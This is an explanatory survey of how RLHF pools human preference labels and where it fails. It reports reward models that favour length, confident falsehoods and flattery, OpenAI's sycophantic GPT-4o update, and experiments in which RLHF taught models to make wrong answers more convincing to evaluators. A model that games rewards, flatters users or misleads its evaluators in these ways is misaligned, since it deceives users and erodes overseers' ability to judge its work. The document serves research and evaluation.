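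Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe conditions under which labellers gain nothing by lying. The conditions are that labellers choose consistently and judge the same mix of two-way choices that the finished model will face, that the model picks each option with the probability its scores imply, and that each labeller's share of the labels is the same on every question. Pooled training then affects people as if the model settled each choice by copying a labeller drawn at random, so a labeller who lies only makes the model copy a choice they dislike.

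The result also requires that people's values depend linearly on a fixed set of features. The assumption about probabilities matters most for RLHF. If training pushes the model hard towards the highest-scoring answer, a small change in the scores can change which answer that is, and labelers can again benefit from lying.

### Alternatives to a single pooled score

Several methods try to preserve more of the disagreement. They would give people quite different answers in the example where 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B:

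| Method | What people get | Average value | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled scores, consistent choosers | A for everyone | 0.36 | 0 |
| Pooled scores, noisy choosers with sensitivity 5 | B for everyone | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Protecting the worse-off group | A 45% of the time, B 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Personalisation | each group's favourite | 0.76 | 0.60 |

None of the papers on these methods identifies a commercial chatbot trained with them, but developers publish too little about their training to rule out that one exists. The closest known practice is Meta's use of separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2, though each model still pooled different people's labels.

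### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. It works with ordinary pooled labels and needs no record of who gave them. In one version, the model produces a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer, and predicts

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

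where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the prediction is 76%. If both spreads are 3, it falls to 59%. A wide spread is a sign that something missing from the data, such as the labeller's identity, affects how people judge the answer.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons. Labellers had judged half of them for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and the combined training data did not record which question each labeller had answered. The test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time. With only the harmlessness labels, the figure was 3.7%, and with both it was 25.1%.

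A version of the new method that spreads probability over fixed score levels did worse, at 32.1%. The researchers then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their score range, which cut the figure to 13.4% and left the model just as accurate at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts.

Ranking by the bottom of the range suits cases where a bad answer could do serious harm, but it suits the Pell Grant example less well. In the version with a mean and a spread, the range extends equally far above and below the mean, so an answer that a few people love and nobody hates still gets a low bottom end. The method also detects disagreement without identifying who disagrees. If a developer knows which criterion each labeller followed, training a separate reward model for each criterion is simpler.

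### Protecting the group that does worst

Developers can also sort labellers into groups, fit a reward model to each group's labels, and train the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. They need to know each labeller's group, or have enough labels from each person to work it out.

In the example, always giving B leaves the first group with 0.50 and the second with 1. Mixing in A brings both to 0.55. Strictly maximizing the worst-off group's score therefore means choosing the mix, even though the second group loses 0.45 and the first gains only 0.05. It also requires scores on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. Adding ten to all of one group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but could change which group appears worst off.

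Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a gentler rule that maximises average value while guaranteeing each person a minimum. They used a model that chooses between two options at random as everyone's zero point. From a dataset of chatbot comparisons, they estimated the preferences of 2,387 people and how each would fare. Under pooled training, some people did worse than they would have with random choices. Guaranteeing a minimum protected these people, but raising it lowered the average. Most of that drop came from meeting the minimum for a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. The researchers did not train a chatbot this way, and the method needs several labels that can be traced to each person.

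A model can also give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for groups that overlap, such as students and parents. It needs only one comparison per person, but the developer must know everyone's groups both during training and when the model is in use. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, meaning it got 93% of the best value that any single mix of coffees could have given it. With Nash learning, which treats everyone alike, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, or 78% of that value.

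### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority contest. If one answer beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it. In the example with 51 and 49 people, the lottery chooses A, whereas Borda count chooses B. Adding or removing C doesn't change the lottery's choice.

Sometimes no answer beats all the others. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time. Choosing at random is reasonable for poems, but it would be an odd way for a chatbot to decide whether to answer a medical question.

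Nash learning applies the same idea to a language model. The developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without placing all the answers on one scale. The developer then trains the chatbot against versions of itself until people would not, on average, prefer any alternative to it. The method needs only ordinary pooled comparisons, with no record of who gave them.

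Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, which is 2.34 at a sensitivity of 4.6. The guarantee holds however the developer samples the comparisons. But labels from people who choose consistently don't show how strongly they prefer an answer, so if 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, Nash learning still picks A. Halpern and colleagues add that near-duplicate answers can change a maximal lottery, though exact copies can't.

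### Personalisation

Personalisation avoids some disputes by giving different people different answers. Training a separate reward model for every user would take far too many labels, so researchers usually learn a few shared patterns of preference and estimate how strongly each one applies to a given user. The training data must link several comparisons to each labeller, and the finished system needs at least a few choices from each new user.

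This is the best method in the table, and it suits matters such as tone and length. It can't settle disputes about answers that affect people other than the user, such as instructions for making a weapon. Halpern and colleagues also note concerns that personalised models could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. OpenAI lets users give ChatGPT custom instructions and have it remember details about them, but these features aren't evidence that the company trains on individual rewards.

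A developer can use many of these methods by keeping an anonymous code for each labeller and asking each one for more than one comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of preference in a crowd. For example, if 100 labellers split 60 to 40 in favour of couplets, a second comparison would show whether they all lean slightly towards couplets or hold strong opposing tastes. About 60% of those who chose couplets will do so again on a similar pair if everyone leans slightly, compared with nearly all of them if tastes are strong and opposed.

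## Testing the trained model for errors the labellers share

Pooling labels removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that most labellers make. If 60% of them pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers, the reward model scores that answer 0.41 higher. Collecting more labels only makes that estimate more precise, and taking majority votes increases the bias.

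Training then enlarges the mistake. In an idealised form of RLHF, the probability of each answer $y$ depends on how often the starting model gave it and on its reward $r$:

$$P_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto P_{\text{start}}(y) \times e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the training, which is higher when the developer sets a smaller penalty for straying from the starting model. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and those answers all score 0.41 higher than the rest because labellers preferred them 60 to 40. Training raises the share of flattering answers to 27% at a strength of 1, 65% at 5, and 94% at 10.

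Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one that scores highest. In this example, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is flattering 97% of the time, regardless of the size of the gap. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule: training makes a behaviour more common when the starting model's answers that show it have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than those that don't. Strong training gives extra weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptionally well-written flattering answers can make flattery more common even if it scores lower on average. A test of a lightly trained model could miss this effect.

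### OpenAI's over-optimisation experiment

In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against one early reward model, varying the penalty for straying from the starting model. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. They judged that light training improved the summaries. With harder training, their approval fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

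The reward model had learned from a limited number of comparisons of fairly similar summaries. Training hard against it produced summaries unlike these, and its scores for them were a poor guide to quality. The researchers saw the same pattern with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Labellers' approval peaked sooner and at a lower level under ROUGE, so the reward model was still the better target.

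In this experiment the labellers could see that the summaries had got worse. The reward model had imitated the labellers' judgements poorly, and a developer can find such a fault by asking labellers again. Errors that the labellers share are harder to find because the labellers' approval rises along with the reward model's score.

### Length

Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve summaries, then compared how other people and reward models rated the two versions. Across all edits, people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, these rates fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. So the reward model showed a stronger bias towards length than any people showed on the same edits.

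That bias affected the finished model, which wrote longer summaries. Labellers preferred them to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after the researchers controlled for length. Length explained roughly a third of the model's lead over a model trained only to imitate human summaries. But a longer summary can cover more of the post, so some of that third may have been a real improvement.

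Chat models gained even more from length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on answer length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still ranks exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way models game a reward.

Some recent reward models favour longer answers much less strongly, or favour shorter ones. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The answers its reward model chose were only 7.5% longer on average than those it rejected, and it picked the longest of the five on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Four of them identified the correct solution more often when it was concise, in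 one case 81.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% when it was long-winded. A buyer therefore can't assume that a reward model favours long answers, or that it favours short ones.

Subtracting points for length, the obvious remedy, can make a model worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training a small Llama model against one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. The penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens (word fragments) to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty didn't change the model's confidence or trivia accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change in either case, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have missed the problem.

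Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers well. They reviewed 30 published attempts to correct reward models' biases and found that none reported enough to rule out such a side effect.

### Confident falsehoods

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2022 reward model scored a polished wrong answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance, a weakness much like its labellers' liking for replies with dead web links. When the question was how American presidential elections work, the model scored a fluent account of the Electoral College much higher than a reply that apologised for not knowing and suggested Google. The account contained wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors, which is actually the number of electoral votes a candidate needs to win.

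This was the reward model's worst failure on Anthropic's test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The two other errors it made with high confidence were similar, in that it preferred a thorough but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the wrong election answer themselves, and the reward model had trained only on text written by AI models, which may be partly why it did so badly. Few labellers would like "I don't know" as an answer either. A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance probably has to ask for that explicitly, because the honest reply looks lazy in an ordinary comparison.

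### Flattery

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and then measured how well each feature predicted the labeller's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

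The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgements, on 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive, flattering reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the flattering reply 45% of the time. The flattering replies were unusually strong because the researchers had chosen each one from 4,096 attempts.

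Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair of replies, one that corrected a user's false belief with an explanation and one that flattered the user by agreeing. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. None of them was the user being flattered, so those who chose the flattering reply were responding to a convincing argument rather than to flattery.

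Shapira and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer public reward models. For each question from a mistaken user, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, because people may reward agreement with their own misconceptions. Nobody has yet tested this by having different people write the prompts and judge the answers.

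The best evidence that labellers are less to blame comes from Meta. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons:

| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Public votes on Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
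| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Labellers' preference for answers that agree with the user is modest, and it is often largest where the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their preference for flattery is too weak and inconsistent to support the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, and the example at the start of this section shows how strong training can amplify a lean of that size. A reward model may also learn to favour agreement in general from cases where agreement was deserved. The results also vary with the kind of claim. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, chosen answers were 23.4 points more agreeable on Chatbot Arena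 but 2.3 points less agreeable in Community Alignment. The people, prompts and instructions all differed between these projects, so it isn't clear which of them a buyer should copy.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

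OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so the episode doesn't show what user ratings would have done alone.

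Before OpenAI released an update that turned out to be sycophantic, its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

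### Persuasive wrong answers

A model can also learn to make its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers hired on Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

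The researchers compared each model before and after ordinary RLHF. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how the students checked them.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from public votes on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
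| Reading, from people's judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, from the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the models were correct barely more often. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators weren't getting lazier. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on their tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

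The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, and the results don't show which effect is larger. The time limits also matter, because the correct answers came from careful readers who had no limit.

### Voting on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes produce a widely quoted ranking of models. Wen and colleagues describe such voters as untrained and anonymous, and say they often spend as little as a minute on a judgement.

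LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. Style turned out to have a strong effect on the ranking. To correct for it, the site adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r_A - r_B) - \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)}$$

Here $s$ measures a feature such as length or the use of headings, bold text and lists, and $\gamma$ is how much voters value that feature, estimated from all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41, and its answers are one unit longer. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 for length, the corrected gap is 0.16, and A would win only 54% of the time against an answer of equal length.

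Newer models also appeal to voters in other ways. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that these models sounded more emotionally expressive, so in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* they extended the correction to emoji and positive sentiment. Arena cautions that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may simply be better. Longer answers may be better too, so the correction can take away credit that a model deserves. It also can't account for persuasive falsehoods, because nobody can count them automatically. The correction changes the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still trains on voters' taste for style.

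### Tests a buyer can run

During training, the developer saves copies of the model at several stages and has labellers compare each copy's responses with the starting model's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the average reward has risen by 1 point, labellers should prefer the newer model about 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the reward model has become unreliable, and the developer should stop training or continue with new labels.

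Anthropic ran a cheaper test. It split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then used one to train the assistant and the other to score it. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. But both halves came from the same workers, so if those workers tended to favour answers with dead links, both reward models would too, and the test would miss the error. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o had the same limitation.

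**Expert re-grading.** Experts with no time limit grade answers from before and after training, without knowing which are which, and ordinary labellers judge the same answers under normal conditions. The warning sign is approval rising faster than correctness, as Wen and colleagues found. Detecting a rise as large as 41% to 65% in the share of wrong answers that labellers approve takes about 70 wrong answers from each version. If the model is right 80% of the time, that means about 350 questions, which most buyers can afford even at specialist rates.

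The simplest way to test for length bias is to compare only answers of similar length. A more direct test of the reward model is to edit good answers to make them shorter and better, as OpenAI did. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length, on the trained model's own outputs and with at least two different starting models. User profiles are also worth including in the test, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

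The developer plants a mistake in a good answer and checks whether people and the reward model still prefer the original. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model chose the correct version 97.2% of the time. Anyone who read the post could spot that error, but spotting a wrong number of electors takes outside knowledge, so the test set should include mistakes of that kind too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowdworkers, experts and language models, and reported a "concerning bias" in how they rated answers with factual errors.

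The buyer can find out what to fix by testing the labellers and the reward model separately. If the labellers catch an error and the reward model misses it, more labels on examples of that error should help. If the labellers miss it too, buying more labels from them will make the problem worse.

### Whether better instructions, tools or AI help would fix it

Better instructions work when labellers can see the fault but didn't know it mattered. OpenAI's labellers stopped favouring copied text after the company retrained them. But Anthropic's instruction to reward honesty didn't make people click on links, and no instruction would help a reader find a subtle fallacy in three minutes.

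Fact-checking tools can catch some errors that instructions can't prevent. A program can test every web link before a labeller sees the answer, which would remove broken links with almost no effort. Internet access might have helped Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers with the harder misconceptions. However, the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the code, which is a very good check, and they still approved more wrong programs after the model was trained. Their tests covered the cases they thought of, and the model had learned to pass tests like those. Labellers with tools also need more time, and help from someone who knows where mistakes are likely to be.

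An AI assistant can read a long passage quickly and point out likely errors for a person to check. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried to detect wrong programs from their own model's internal activity. The method they used had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on theirs.

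Replacing labellers with AI judges doesn't remove the shared errors either. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, GPT-4 as a judge also prefers long answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small model with an AI judge whose criteria stressed them. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with the same values played down. The effect is small, but most developers would approve of the criteria that produced it.

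Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough points from answers that agree with a user's false belief to keep training from making the model more sycophantic. This needs a reliable detector of such agreement, and training could teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. Training on correctness is the stronger remedy where a program or an expert can establish the right answer. Advice, essays and poems often have no right answer, so developers will still depend on labellers' judgement for these and should keep paying someone else to check it.

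## Asking whose preferences the labels represent

When a question has no right answer, a model trained on labels takes on the tastes of the people who provided them. OpenAI ran an optional, anonymous survey of the labellers on each of two early projects.

| | Summarisation project, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 21 | 19 |
| Largest nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
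| Women | 62% | 44% |
| University degree | about 85% | 89% |
| Oldest age group with anyone in it | 50–59 | 55–64 |

These percentages represent very few people. In the InstructGPT survey, 22% is four labellers, and the only African was from Zimbabwe. Still, the surveys are unusually informative. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

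The survey counted people, not labels, and a few busy workers can supply much of a dataset, so it doesn't show that InstructGPT had Filipino or Bangladeshi tastes. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that labellers were only one influence. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled the awkward cases. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model, and for most of the project OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers say they aligned the model to one particular group's preferences, and they don't claim it was the right group.

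### Checking against other labellers

OpenAI's tests on labellers whose choices it had kept out of training went well, but they are weak evidence about the public's preferences. Those labellers all came from the same vendors as the training labellers, so they were probably also young, educated and comfortable in English.

GPT-3 was also a weak baseline for InstructGPT, because it often failed to do what the prompt asked. A devout grandmother and an atheist student could both prefer InstructGPT and still disagree about what it should say on religion.

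Average accuracy can also hide a group whose choices the reward model can't predict at all. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had not been trained on. A model could reach that average by predicting 70.6% of choices correctly for 95% of people and doing no better than chance for the other 5%.

### Asking people in 75 countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour to talk to chatbots. The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no guidance on what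 made an answer good.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement is noise, since ratings from random samples of 100 people did not clearly separate the top ten models. People in different places also asked about different things, but participants disagreed about answers even to nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists.

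Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting one group choose a model for everybody. They drew samples of 10 to 100 people, let each sample pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited others. In the US data, smaller samples were more likely to make a poor choice. Samples of 100 men chose worse for the population than samples of 100 drawn from everyone. Samples of 100 white people chose models that slightly raised average satisfaction across the whole population but lowered it among people who weren't white.

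No model suited everyone. When the most popular one appeared beside three others picked at random, Americans chose it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A close second choice counts the same as a model someone hates, so people who chose another model may still have been happy with this one.

PRISM's participants were far more varied than OpenAI's team of 40, but they weren't representative of humanity. They all spoke English and had signed up to Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the group leaned white, Western and educated.

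### Preferences for answers that nobody offers

A varied group of labellers can't show what they want if all the answers they see are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want it to draw on their faith, and others would want secular comfort. If the model writes four secular answers, the labellers' choices among them can't reveal this difference.

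The researchers, most of them at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants picked the best of four answers to everyday prompts. The researchers chose three of the answers to express different values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or security versus individual freedom. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

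People in every country varied widely on these values, but when the study's 21 language models answered in English, they clustered at the secular and individualist end, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores. However, the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, so it shows how people divide over answers with a clear slant, but not how many of them dislike the ordinary ones.

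Developers normally generate each candidate answer separately. On average, a set of four answers made this way included a traditional one for only 15% of prompts. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers then tested whether training could teach a model each set of values, using an AI judge to pick the answers that fitted. The fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time when trained on separately generated candidates, but roughly 70% to 90% of the time when trained on the varied ones. Changing the prompt in this way costs little and needs no new labellers.

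Meta used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues count 115 labellers behind Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Each choice has a code for the person who made it, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where individuals differ.

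Only part of Community Alignment, covering 2,215 people, is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The YouGov samples also matched each country's mix of education and region. A labelling project with thousands of workers can still be less representative than an ordinary opinion poll.

### How the mix of raters changes the model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested whether such differences between people carry over into trained models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to prompts about gender, using a scale from 1 to 5 for qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more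 emotionally aware than white participants did.

The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's toxicity measure. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored just under 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', as did models trained on white people's ratings compared with Black people's.

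GPT-4o-mini did that scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the raters had disagreed about what counts as emotionally aware. A model may therefore have scored lower partly because it learned a different standard for emotional awareness than the judge used. Raters within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44. Knowing that a labeller is a conservative or a woman gives a developer fairly little help in predicting what that labeller will choose.

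The way the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference to toxicity than the raters' gender did:

| What the models trained on | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority vote, and conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because averaging did almost as well even though it also reduces each answer to one number. An average of 1, 1 and 5 still reflects the rating of the person who found the answer highly toxic, whereas a majority vote discards it. Keeping only unanimous answers may have done poorly simply because raters disagreed about 85% of the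 time, which left very little data.

Less toxicity also doesn't mean fairer representation. If a minority had rated the answers as less toxic than everyone else did, keeping its ratings could have increased toxicity instead.

### Delphi and the average moral judgement

Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, was the clearest attempt to turn crowd judgements into a standard of conduct. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) assembled 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations and trained a language model to predict them. A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a verdict.

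Delphi handled small changes of wording well. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as fine, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It classified throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude. On situations held back from training, Delphi matched the crowd's judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The public sent Delphi's online demonstration more than four million queries.

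Delphi was trained to give a high probability to the judgement each crowd worker had written. If 70% of workers would call an act rude and 30% would call it fine, a perfectly trained model gives "rude" a probability of 0.7. A user who sees only the most likely answer sees "rude" and can't tell that 30% of workers would disagree.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and others conceded that a model like Delphi might reproduce the results of a poll of the same population. But they argued that nobody could reasonably expect it to do more than mimic those people, or to have learned a general sense of ethics, as its name, borrowed from the Greek oracle, implies. Delphi's 92.8% score measures agreement with the crowd, so it doesn't answer this objection. A model trained on judgements from 1950 about who may marry whom could score just as well on other judgements from 1950.

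In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of what people judge to be right, and acknowledge its "pervasive biases and inconsistencies". They defend the approach by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed building up an account of ethics from many people's moral judgements, and later added principles of justice to work down from. When common-sense judgements and principles of justice conflict, either may have to give way. Jiang and colleagues meant Delphi to supply only the common-sense judgements. They also argue that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so teaching them nothing about morality isn't a neutral choice.

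That is a reasonable defence of collecting the judgements, but most of the criticism still applies, because somebody has to decide which popular beliefs to overrule, and more labels from the same crowd won't settle that.

### Stand-ins, witnesses or decision-makers

Part of the trouble with Delphi is that its builders and its critics had different ideas of what the crowd's job was. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that labellers might be doing. They might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They might give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they might have authority to decide how the model behaves, as representatives of the people it affects.

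Suppose 60 of 100 labellers say a chatbot shouldn't repeat the offensive words in a song. If the labellers are judging on the designers' behalf, either the 40 or the 60 have misread the company's policy, and the designers can overrule all 100. If their answers are evidence of public opinion, the 60% is the finding, and recording only "offensive" loses much of that information. If they have the authority to decide, the vote may settle the matter, in which case the company has to accept the result even if it dislikes it.

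| Labellers' job | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in for the designers | people who judge as the designers do | gold questions, agreement | a single verdict is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a fact | people with relevant knowledge | agreement | a single verdict is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a community's views | a representative sample, or people who know the community well | neither gold questions nor agreement | keep the share on each side |
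| Decide for the public | a random, representative sample | neither gold questions nor agreement | majority rule is a starting point, but fairness may require something else |

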